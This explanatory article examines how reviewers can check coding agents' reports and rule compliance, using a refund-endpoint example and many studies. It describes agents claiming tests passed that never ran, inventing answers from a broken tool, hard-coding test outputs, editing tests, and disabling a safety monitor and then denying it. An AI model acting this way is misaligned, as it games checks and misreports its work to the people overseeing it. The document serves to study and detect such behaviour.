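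In four of the six contradicted reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that the finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, although the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The refund agent could break R1 this way without inventing anything if it ran the tests, made one last edit, committed, and reported the earlier result.

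The other two reports contradicted feedback or audits that the agent had already seen. Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the evaluator had given both practice cases 5 points out of 100 and found no matching citations. In an improvement task, GPT-5.5 described changes from a later revision that was never included in the delivered version.

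An agent's work can fail even when nothing in the log contradicts its report. In the building tasks, the delivered agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on held-out cases, yet the coding agent claimed in more than half of the final reports that the work was complete. Wang and colleagues did not count failures on those cases against a report, because the coding agent had no chance to see them. Comparing a report with the log therefore tests whether the agent described its work accurately, but gives a reviewer much less evidence about whether the work meets the requirement.

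### How a killed process became a confirmed result

Some reports, such as the summaries Claude Code makes of long conversations, are read by another agent. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents one case in which such a summary was wrong.

In July 2026, the paper's author used Claude Code to run a script that was supposed to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the answers in a file. The first two answers appeared in the terminal, but the system stopped the script for running too long before it could save them. The script returned exit code 143, which means that another process told it to end. The automatic summary nevertheless recorded both queries as completed, with specific results.

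A new session, running on a different version of the model, inherited the summary and treated the two results as established. A separate chat session did the same when the author mentioned them there. Nobody noticed the mistake until someone opened the output file, which listed 11 attempts, all of them failures.

The summary was partly based on evidence, since the two answers had appeared on the screen. But output on the screen does not show that a result was saved, and the summary omitted the exit code that would have shown the next session there was a problem. The claim looked like any other line in the summary, such as a note of what the user had asked for. The paper proposes that summaries keep every command's exit code and mark a command's results as unconfirmed if it ended abnormally.

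This is one documented case from one user, who also describes three related failures from the same two days. The paper infers the cause from what happened, because Anthropic has not published enough about how the summaries work to confirm it. The case shows that a false claim can enter the audit trail without any agent reporting to a person, but not how often summaries go wrong.

For the shop, suppose the system killed the test run for R1 halfway through, after the first 200 tests had passed. If a summary kept "200 tests passed" but omitted the exit code, the agent in a later session could write "all tests pass" in good faith, because the report would match everything in its context.

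### Error, overclaiming and deception

A false report can arise in at least three ways. In an *error*, the agent had some basis for its claim, such as a misleading line of output, but the claim was wrong. *Overclaiming* is asserting more than the available evidence supports, such as saying "it works" when the agent has only shown that the code builds. In *deception*, the agent had information that the claim was false but made it anyway to create a false impression.

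Comparing an agent's report with the log is a good way to find overclaiming, because it requires only the claim and the evidence. It can also separate some errors from invention. An agent may have misread a misleading line in the log, but misreading cannot explain a reported result that has no source there.

One group of researchers tested for this difference by having a language model judge about 8,600 coding-agent sessions, taken from SWE-chat and from their own use of such agents. For each statement an agent made about what it had done or verified, the model looked for evidence in the transcript. It flagged statements that the evidence contradicted and claims of checks that had never happened. It did not flag a statement if the agent had disclosed the specific gap or lacked the knowledge needed to report accurately.

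The researchers looked for three forms of false reporting: expressing certainty about something the agent could not check, leaving out an error that appeared in its tool output, and reporting work that never took place. They classed a case as severe if it had serious consequences or if the conduct was flagrant, and accepted each severe verdict only after using a second model to generate arguments against it. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, far below 37%, mainly because ordinary overstatements do not qualify. The researchers warn that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, since finding one means checking the whole transcript.

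In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a design and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all 16 times. The agent still wrote down a specific choice for each question and committed the list to the repository, in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

Even this case does not establish deception. The log shows that the model had no answer to misread, but not why it supplied one. On a larger scale, Tang and colleagues could not determine from the log what caused about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. They suggest that training may reward correct code and messages that announce completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. If that is right, agents could routinely overclaim without intending to mislead, though neither Tang's team nor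 Yang's tested this.

A single report can also understate an agent's work in one place and overstate it in another. In one of the improvement tasks that Wang and colleagues audited, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two practice tasks had scored zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22. The same report left out four tasks on which performance had dropped in the delivered version. Someone who saw only the omission might suspect concealment, but the first mistake suggests carelessness with the record.

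Stronger evidence of deception would be a log that shows the model noting in its reasoning that a test failed, then telling the user in its next message that the test passed. Many logs don't include the model's reasoning. When they do, that reasoning is still text from the same model, so finding that it contradicts the agent's report is stronger evidence of deception than finding that it agrees is of honesty.

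The cause of a false "all tests pass" may hardly matter when deciding whether to merge a pull request, but it matters more when deciding how far to trust the other records. After an honest error, the session log is still a sensible place to check what happened. If an agent is trying to conceal something and can edit the log, the reviewer needs a record that the agent didn't write and can't edit.

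Asking the agent is a weaker remedy than the SWE-chat cases suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed on its Alignment Research Blog that an agent had removed a monitoring system during an internal coding task and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The taxonomy of Yang and colleagues could have included such a case only if the agent later admitted it. Their data therefore describe what happens after an agent concedes a false claim, and a reviewer cannot use them to estimate how often an agent will keep repeating one.

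## What does a passing test show?

Suppose the refund agent accurately reported that it ran the full test suite on the final commit and that every test passed. R1 requires only that the agent run the suite, so the agent complied with it. The result is also evidence about R5, the rule that refunds over 500 dollars need a manager's approval, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the tests check.

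An *assertion* is a line in a test that compares the actual outcome with the expected one, and the test fails if any assertion is false. A pass therefore shows that the test's assertions held for the inputs it used, on the exact version of the code that ran and in one environment, which includes the machine, the installed libraries and the data.

A test can pass partly by luck, because some faults appear only in some runs. For this reason, Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran each crash-triggering input ten times and counted a crash as fixed only if it never occurred in those runs.

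A test suite can pass even though the agent broke a rule. There may be no test for that rule, or the agent may have written or changed the test itself. The test may also have used a mock in place of the relevant code, or the result may come from an earlier revision.

### A suite that passes while large refunds skip approval

For the shop, the agent has written a refund function, shown here in simplified Python, and three tests.

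```python
def refund(payment, amount, approved_by=None):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > payment.balance:
        raise InvalidAmount()
    payment.balance -= amount
    return "refunded"

def test_small_refund():
    payment = Payment(balance=800)
    assert refund(payment, 40) == "refunded"
    assert payment.balance == 760

def test_refund_cannot_exceed_payment():
    payment = Payment(balance=100)
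    with pytest.raises(InvalidAmount):
        refund(payment, 150)

def test_large_refund_with_approval():
    payment = Payment(balance=800)
    assert refund(payment, 600, approved_by="manager") == "refunded"
```

The line with `pytest.raises` checks that the code beneath it raises the named error. All three tests pass, but the function never uses `approved_by`, so anyone can refund 600 dollars without a manager's approval.

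The suite doesn't cover R5, despite the test name `test_large_refund_with_approval`, because a function that ignores approvals also lets an approved refund through. A coverage tool, which counts the lines of code that run during the tests, wouldn't expose the problem. It would report 100% because the three tests run every line of the function, and it cannot count lines that the agent never wrote.

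Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* describes the same gap for the same refund rule. What the suite lacks is one assertion, that a large refund without approval stops with an error:

```python
def test_large_refund_without_approval():
    payment = Payment(balance=800)
    with pytest.raises(ApprovalRequired):
        refund(payment, 600)
```

On the agent's code this test fails, because the refund goes through and no error appears.

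### Deleting the check to see which tests fail

The agent now adds two lines to the function, just before it changes the balance:

```python
    if amount > 500 and approved_by is None:
        raise ApprovalRequired()
```

All four tests pass, but a reviewer who sees only "4 passed" can't tell whether any of them depends on the approval check. The reviewer can find out by deleting the two lines in a copy of the code and running the suite again. If every test still passes, the suite cannot detect the violation. Republic World recommends this experiment for the approval check. Software engineers call the general technique *mutation testing*. They plant small faults and count how many the tests catch.

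| Version of the function | The agent's three tests | The added test |
|---|---|---|
| With the approval check | Pass | Passes |
| Check deleted | Pass | Fails |
| Limit changed from 500 to 5,000 dollars | Pass | Fails |
| Check also blocks refunds of exactly 500 dollars | Pass | Passes |

The agent's three tests give the same result in every row, so passing them provides no evidence about R5. The added test detects a missing check or a limit that is far too high, but detecting an error at exactly 500 dollars would require another test that uses that amount.

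The repaired function also accepts any value for `approved_by`, so a cashier could type their own name, and none of the four tests reveals this fault. Deleting the check shows that a test can detect one way of breaking R5, but a reviewer has to think of the other ways.

The same experiment works on tests that the agent wrote, and the reviewer doesn't have to trust the names or comments in them.

### Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones

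An agent that can see the tests can keep editing the program until they pass. To check whether the program does more than satisfy those tests, researchers use held-out tests, which the agent cannot see or edit and which run after it has finished. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a similar separation for research tasks. Its tasks have one scorer that the agent can read, and sometimes edit, and another in an isolated container that recomputes the result on data the agent never had.

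*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The researchers subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one to get what they call the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for.

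The agents tested were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests differed widely.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
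| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |

Codex was asked to build a compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program recognized each test program and returned the stored output. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search procedure around the agent discarded it because it didn't have the best visible score. A team that runs an agent several times and keeps the version that passes the most tests could make the same mistake.

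Such deliberate exploits were rare. The database failed in a more typical way. Each feature worked alone, but the code for grouping could not find columns that came from a join. Calling that failure "reward hacking" is misleading, since the agent may simply have been unable to build a coherent database. When the team added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, so some of the combinations were probably just hard to program.

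A reviewer who sees only the visible results gets the same wrong impression whatever the cause. The risk grows with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap on tasks under 10,000 lines was 21 points. A refund endpoint is far smaller than any of these programs, so its reviewer has less reason to expect that two features that work separately will fail together.

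Held-out tests are also finite, so passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct. If nobody had thought of the cashier, a held-out suite for R5 would miss that fault too.

### What maintainers' tests add

Developers who fix a bug often add a test that records how the program should behave afterwards. Le and colleagues hid such tests from AI agents and used them to check the agents' repairs. They collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with an input that triggered it, the project's existing tests, and the hidden tests the developers had added with their own fix. Three Claude models each tried to fix every bug, using the same harness.

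| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' added tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 101 repairs stopped the crash, and 33 of those (32.7%) failed the developers' tests.

These counts give a likelihood ratio for a real check. By the developers' tests, 68 of the 112 repairs by Opus 4.7 were right and 44 were wrong. All 68 right repairs stopped the crash, but so did 33 of the 44 wrong ones, or 75%. The likelihood ratio is 1.00 / 0.75, or about 1.33. Learning that the crash has stopped should therefore raise a reviewer's confidence that the repair is right only slightly, from about 61% to about 67%.

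One of the bugs shows how a repair can stop a crash and still be wrong. In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` builds a list between two endpoints, and the call `range(9.9, [])` caused a crash. The developers corrected the faulty condition. A more defensive repair would raise an error whenever either endpoint is not text. Both repairs stop the crash and pass the older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` and convert the text to a number. The defensive repair rejects that call, and only the test that the developers added detects the mistake.

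An endpoint that refused every refund over 500 dollars would also satisfy R5 without being useful. `test_large_refund_with_approval` would fail on that endpoint, although it cannot detect a missing check.

Security requirements are easy to leave out of a test suite because a program can do everything its users ask without meeting them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks and found repairs that passed functional checks but omitted required security controls, as the refund function did with the approval. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

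### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Some requirements never become tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had software maintainers judge agents' changes directly. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects that scores each solution with tests.

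Four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 contributions by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each change. Of these contributions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether good work had failed them.

Maintainers can disagree about a good change, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

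Their reasons included poor code quality, breaking other code, and failing to solve the issue. A messy but working change matters little to someone checking R5, although many rule files do contain style rules. A change that passes the tests without solving the issue is more serious.

The study doesn't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, and the models are at least a year old. The 68% also suggests that human approval is a weaker standard than one might assume, since the same projects had accepted all of those changes before.

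### Tests that the agent wrote or changed

When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can enter both. If it misreads the limit in R5 as 5,000 dollars, it will probably write a check for 5,000 dollars and a test that tries 6,000. The test will pass, and deleting the check will make the test fail, as it should. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the number in the test with the number in the rule.

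Many agent-written tests check less than their file names suggest. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. In the test files from five of the models, print statements outnumbered assertions. (The sixth, GPT-5.2, wrote too few test files to compare.) On issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task. Printing a value can help the agent understand the program, but it doesn't make the test fail if the value is wrong. If a log shows that `test_refund.py` finished without an error, the test may still have checked nothing.

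The kind of assertion missing from the refund suite is also uncommon. Between 51.5% and 59.7% of each model's assertions compared a result with an exact value, while checks for an expected error, a range or an approximate value together made up only 3.5% to 9.2%. Rules that forbid something often need a test that expects an error.

Chen and colleagues also asked two models to write new test files and two others not to, then compared each with its original run on the same 500 issues. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues both originally and when asked to write tests, though 27 of the issues it solved were different. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a modest loss. All of the models could still run the project's existing tests, so the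 comparison concerns only new test files.

Newer models also rely too much on their own tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, long series of programming requests and graded each one with hidden tests. The agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but passing them barely lowered the chance that the work would fail the hidden tests.

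An agent may also change tests that somebody else wrote. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured this by giving models tests that contradicted the written task. For example, a correct function might return 2 where the altered test expects 3. They told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had broken an instruction. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks when one expected value in each was wrong, and 2.9% of the simpler single-file problems.

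To pass these tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer, or created an object that compares as equal to anything. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the methods are still useful for a reviewer to know. Edits to a test file appear in the code change, where the reviewer can look for weakened assertions and skipped tests. The other methods are in the program's own code and leave the test files unchanged.

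Making the tests read-only stops models from editing them but doesn't prevent the other tricks. Hiding the tests cut the rate of cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had also lost a legitimate source of feedback.

### When the test runs against a stand-in

Payment software often depends on services that a developer doesn't want to call during a test, such as a bank's. Tests replace them with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns prepared responses. Suppose the refund endpoint uses a separate approval service to check whether a manager has approved a refund. A test can replace that service with a mock that always returns "no" and check that the endpoint refuses the refund. Passing this test shows that the endpoint responds correctly to a "no", but not that the real service would return "no" when a cashier approves the refund.

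If the mock always returns an approval, the test covers only approved refunds. If the test replaces the endpoint's whole approval check, it can pass even when the real check does nothing. A reviewer can detect this by deleting the real check and rerunning the test, which will still pass if it never runs that check.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, ran an experiment of this kind on code that agents had delivered. They asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programs could use. Their 222 browser tests click and type in a web page as a user would. These tests need a page to act on, so they ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

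Half of the 18 runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and half used GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests and delivered a real but incomplete library that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. In the other twelve, the agent could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. One of these twelve agents never ran the tests, and the other eleven runs scored 221 or 222.

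In seven of those eleven, the agent had written at least part of the tested behavior directly into the demo, and the library's version of that part was missing or unused. The tests were accurate, but they tested the demo rather than the library. One agent that scored 221 had delivered no library, only an application with 1,758 lines in a single file.

To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. One GPT-5.5 run and one Claude Opus 4.7 run had both scored 222 out of 222. When the researchers disabled the code for resizing columns, all 29 resizing tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in the Claude Opus 4.7 run.

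The experiment covers one task, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions, so it cannot show how often agents do this in ordinary work. The lesson for the shop is to check that the tests call the same refund function that will handle customers' requests.

### Which revision passed?

If the refund agent edits the code after running the test suite, the recorded pass is genuine but applies to an earlier version of the code. Even a one-line edit could remove the approval check.

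Cuadron and Gupta measured how often later work breaks a test that used to pass. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent received the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and worked on the code as it stood after the previous request. After every request, a separate grader ran the hidden tests for all the requests so far.

Depending on the model, 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain of 20 requests broke a test that had passed earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6 Astra's was 35%. If the breakages were spread evenly over the chain, that would be roughly 1% to 3% per request. One more edit is therefore unlikely to break a passing test, but a pass from twenty edits ago is poor evidence about the current code.

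A language model sorted the failed requests by cause. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause was that the agent had broken behavior unrelated to the request. A developer who reruns only the refund tests after a change to the refund code would miss such damage elsewhere in the shop, which is a good reason for R1 to require the full suite.

A test result can support R1 only if the record identifies the revision tested. The record should contain the commit's identifier, the test command and its exit code, and show whether the folder held uncommitted edits. The reviewer can then compare the identifier with the last commit in the pull request. The record should also list the installed library versions, because the same commit can behave differently with newer versions. Cuadron and Gupta froze their library versions so that library changes could not affect their results.

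Merging can create another revision. If a colleague has changed the shop's main version since the agent started, the merged code combines two sets of edits that have never run together, so the test suite needs to run again on the result.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail code that meets every requirement. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of harder programming tasks, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review flagged suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones. Five software engineers then examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

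Some of the tests required code details that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked for requirements that the task had left out. The audit also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

A correct change can fail because of how the tests are installed. Le and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug correctly and also improved an existing test, in a test file that the developers had changed for their own fix. The scoring program could not apply the developers' version on top of the agent's edits, so it recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts could affect about 32% of the cases in one complete run of their dataset. Their later harness restores the affected test files before it adds the developers' tests.

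Tests vary a great deal in how often they reject good work. METR's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests and found valid work for only 1 of 27 issues. People had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests, and the sample is small.

A failing test therefore contradicts a claim about R5 only if the test's assertion follows from R5. Suppose a held-out test checks that the refund endpoint refuses a request with one error code, and the endpoint refuses it with another. The test fails even though no large refund went through without approval. The developers' tests in the Northwestern data may check similar details. If so, some of the 33 repairs that stopped the crash but failed those tests were acceptable alternatives.

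A wrong test can also lead an agent to break a rule. If the shop's limit used to be 1,000 dollars, an old test may still require a 600-dollar refund to go through without approval. Correct code fails that test, and an agent that edits the code until everything passes will remove the protection that R5 requires. *ImpossibleBench* suggests that an agent's response to flawed tests depends heavily on its instructions. On the simpler problems, with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed more than 85% of the impossible tasks when instructed only to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. When instructed to stop and explain any flawed test, it passed 1%. With the same stricter instructions, o3, an older OpenAI model, still passed 33%.

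## Which rules can be checked in the finished code, and which only in the record of the work?

R2 forbids the refund agent from changing the migrations folder. A reviewer can check this without running a test, because the pull request lists every changed file. R4 is harder to check, because an agent can read the whole customer table and still deliver the same code it would have written otherwise.

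It therefore helps to sort rules by where a violation would show:

- R2 is a rule about the result, and so is the part of R3 that concerns which dependencies the project gained. A person or a simple program can read the answer from the code change.
- R5 is about how the endpoint behaves, so somebody has to run the code.
- R1 and the approval in R3 are about the process. The finished code can be identical whether or not the agent ran the tests or asked for permission, so the reviewer needs a record of events.
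- R4 prohibits an action that leaves no mark in the code. To confirm compliance, the reviewer needs a record that would contain every read.
- Some rules turn on meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information". They may stay undecidable even when no record is missing.

| Rule | What the code change shows | What only a log shows | What neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: run the full test suite on the final commit | Whether the agent deleted or disabled tests | Whether the suite ran, on which commit, and with what result | Whether the tests would catch a serious fault |
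| R2: leave the migrations folder unchanged | Any lasting change to the folder | A change that the agent later undid | An undone change that no log recorded |
| R3: no dependency without approval | Which packages the agent added, and their versions | Who approved each one, and when | Whether code the model wrote reproduces someone else's |
| R4: do not read customer data | Customer data, but only if the agent pasted it into a file | Reads through the routes that the log covers | Reads through any other route |
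| R5: large refunds need a manager's approval | Whether the code contains an approval check | What happened in each refund that somebody tried | What happens in cases nobody tried |

### The code change as evidence

A reviewer can rely on the code change to check R2, even though the agent wrote it, because the rule is about the code itself. An agent could leave an edited migration out of its closing message, but an edit left out of its commits would never reach the shop's main version. GitHub, not the agent, produces the list of changed files by comparing two stored versions.

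A short command in Git, the version-control program on which GitHub is built, makes the same comparison for R2:

```
git diff --name-only START FINAL -- migrations/
```

START stands for the identifier of the commit where the agent began, and FINAL for that of the last commit in the pull request. The command lists every file in the folder that differs between the two commits, and prints nothing if none do. The reviewer should take START from the history of the shop's main version, because a comparison that began at the agent's second commit would miss an edit in its first.

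The comparison shows only the net effect of the agent's edits. If the agent edits a migration, runs it on a shared test database and then restores the file, the command prints nothing, although the database structure now includes a change that no file contains. This breaks R2 if "unchanged" applies to the whole session rather than only to the end of it, which the team should decide before anyone reads the records.

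### How many real rules leave a mark in the code?

Human contributors learn a project's habits from reviews of their work. An agent often starts without that history, as *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so projects write the habits down. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined how many of these written instructions a program could check from the files an agent produces. They used a language model to extract 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of public rule files. An instruction qualified if the file stated it directly, it described a concrete action, and a fairly simple program could verify it without seeing the agent's commands.

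The model classified 44.0% of the instructions as checkable in the finished code. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that only 27.7% were, because the model had often misclassified instructions that were vague or about the process. The lower figure is probably more accurate, so a reviewer with only the finished files can check little more than a quarter of the instructions in a typical rule file.

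The model labeled 88% of the direct and concrete instructions about implementation details as checkable in the finished code, compared with 25% of those about building and running the program. For example, an instruction to run the linter, a program that checks code for errors and style, is clear, but the files don't show whether the agent ran it.

A team can sometimes avoid the problem by rewriting a process rule as a rule about the result. A reviewer can check "The final commit passes the linter" by running the linter again, whatever the agent did during its session. This doesn't work for R3, because the team wants the approval itself.

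### When the wording leaves the verdict open

Zhao lists "discloses no identifying information" as the kind of rule that cannot be checked even with the required records. For example, the shop might add a rule that the refund endpoint's logs must not identify customers, and the agent's code might log the order number, postcode and time of each refund. Two careful reviewers can see exactly what the code logs and may still disagree about whether these details together identify someone. They need a definition of identifying information, which further records will not supply.

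The team could instead list the fields that the endpoint may log, and a program could compare the code with the list. This narrower rule is easier to check but protects customers less, because an allowed field such as a free-text note could still contain a name.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the instructions in a rule file into automatic checks, but some instructions are hard to check this way. For example, the rule file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids a component from using another component's storage keys merely to change that other component. A program can find the line that uses the key but can't tell from it why the key is used. ContextCov has a language model judge such cases and issues a warning instead of blocking the change. A person still has to decide whether the warning is right.

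### Stated rules and enforced rules

A rule file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it, as McMillan (2026) notes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) calls Claude Code's rule file a "write-only channel" because developers who write security rules there get no feedback on whether anything will enforce them.

The shop could enforce R2 by blocking any pull request that changes the migrations folder. The build server would run the comparison above on each new commit and fail the build if the comparison printed anything, and GitHub would block the merge until the build passed. This check is meant to protect the database, but it also leaves a dated result for every commit. As long as the agent can't edit the build settings, those results are independent evidence about R2.

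A tool that enforces rules while the agent works can also record attempts to break them. ContextCov intercepts shell commands before they run. VS Code's rule file forbids the command `npm run compile`, and in Sharma's example, an agent that tries to run it gets back the text of the rule and a notice that ContextCov blocked it. The finished code would not show the attempt.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, placed a similar gate between coding agents and a mock web service. The gate checked requests against a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a language model, and logged every decision. It blocked 11 forbidden requests across 5 of the 90 runs. These requests never reached the service or appeared in its log, so an auditor with only that log could not have known that an agent had made them. Dhuri's scoring program also ignored the blocked requests, but Dhuri could still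 count them afterwards from the gate's log.

The gate also logged the requests it allowed. This matters because a log of only blocked requests would be empty both when the agents followed the rules and when somebody had forgotten to switch the gate on.

A gate can block only the actions someone has listed, and many rules are hard to express as a list. Yan examined 481 public rule files for Claude Code and identified 870 passages as security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of such rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command, but it has no built-in control for "Never commit secrets or tokens" because its controls check commands and file paths and can't search a commit for secrets.

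Yan's figures leave out checks that a team writes or installs itself, such as a scanner that searches each commit for passwords, so teams could enforce more rules than Yan counted. They may also enforce fewer, because Yan checked whether a control exists, not whether the project had turned it on. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files.

### How often do agents follow a rule file?

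Stating a rule produces no evidence of whether it was followed, so researchers must collect that evidence themselves to measure compliance. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) did this in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* for rules that open-source projects have written for AI contributors. Their results and those of Voria, Sharma and Dhuri range from no compliance to complete compliance, largely because each study measured different rules.

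| Study | Rules | Evidence | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | Instructions in public rule files that a program could check | Files in real commits | 59.8% on average |
| Yang, He and Zhou | Projects' rules about AI contributions | Code change, command log and messages | 0% to 92%, depending on the rule and the agent |
| Sharma | Instructions that ContextCov turned into checks | Work on 300 benchmark tasks | 67.0% as text only, 88.3% with automatic checks |
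| Dhuri | Rules against eight kinds of coding fault | Final code, with a person reading every flagged line | No confirmed fault, with or without the rule file |

Voria and colleagues had a language model write a small checking program for each instruction. After screening the programs, they ran the remaining ones on 6,541 commits by agents. They got results for 2,053 instructions, about 14% of those they had extracted, and only 18 of the 2,053 concerned security. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. Few instructions were near that average, because agents always followed 54.4% of them and never followed 37.3%.

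Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%. But the split largely remained when the researchers kept only instructions that applied to at least five commits.

Faulty checks are a bigger concern. Of 94 checking programs that a researcher inspected, 27 didn't implement the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was treating an example in the rule file, such as a particular file name, as the requirement. A program with this fault could report that agents never follow an instruction even when they do, so some of the 37.3% may be measurement error. Many of the programs also reported compliance when they found nothing to check. The researchers tried to exclude such cases by running each program only on commits that changed relevant types of file.

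Yang, He and Zhou gave agents 106 issues to fix in 49 projects. Some projects ban AI contributions. Others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a particular step to a person. The table shows how many runs complied when the agent received no reminder of the rule.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
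|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to contribute | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Disclose the use of AI | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Run the required checks | 14 of 26 | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| Leave a step to a person | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

Excluding rules in AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs. The table therefore mostly describes what agents do when they haven't read the rule. GPT-5.5 did well on the required checks because it usually runs checks anyway.

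When the researchers copied the rule into AGENTS.md, disclosure rose to between 60% and 77% for three agents. Only GPT-5.5 declined any banned contributions, and it did so in 3 of 30 runs. Even after a message named the ban and asked for a withdrawal, no agent withdrew its work in more than about a quarter of runs.

A simple program can find a disclosure of AI use in the pull request description but can't tell whether it is true. In some runs, DeepSeek and GPT-5.3-Codex credited the work to Claude, and agents sometimes ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part. Yang, He and Zhou could detect the wrong names because they knew which model had run. They could also find claims that "all tests pass" with no matching command in the log. A maintainer who receives only the pull request has no record of which model ran and no log to check.

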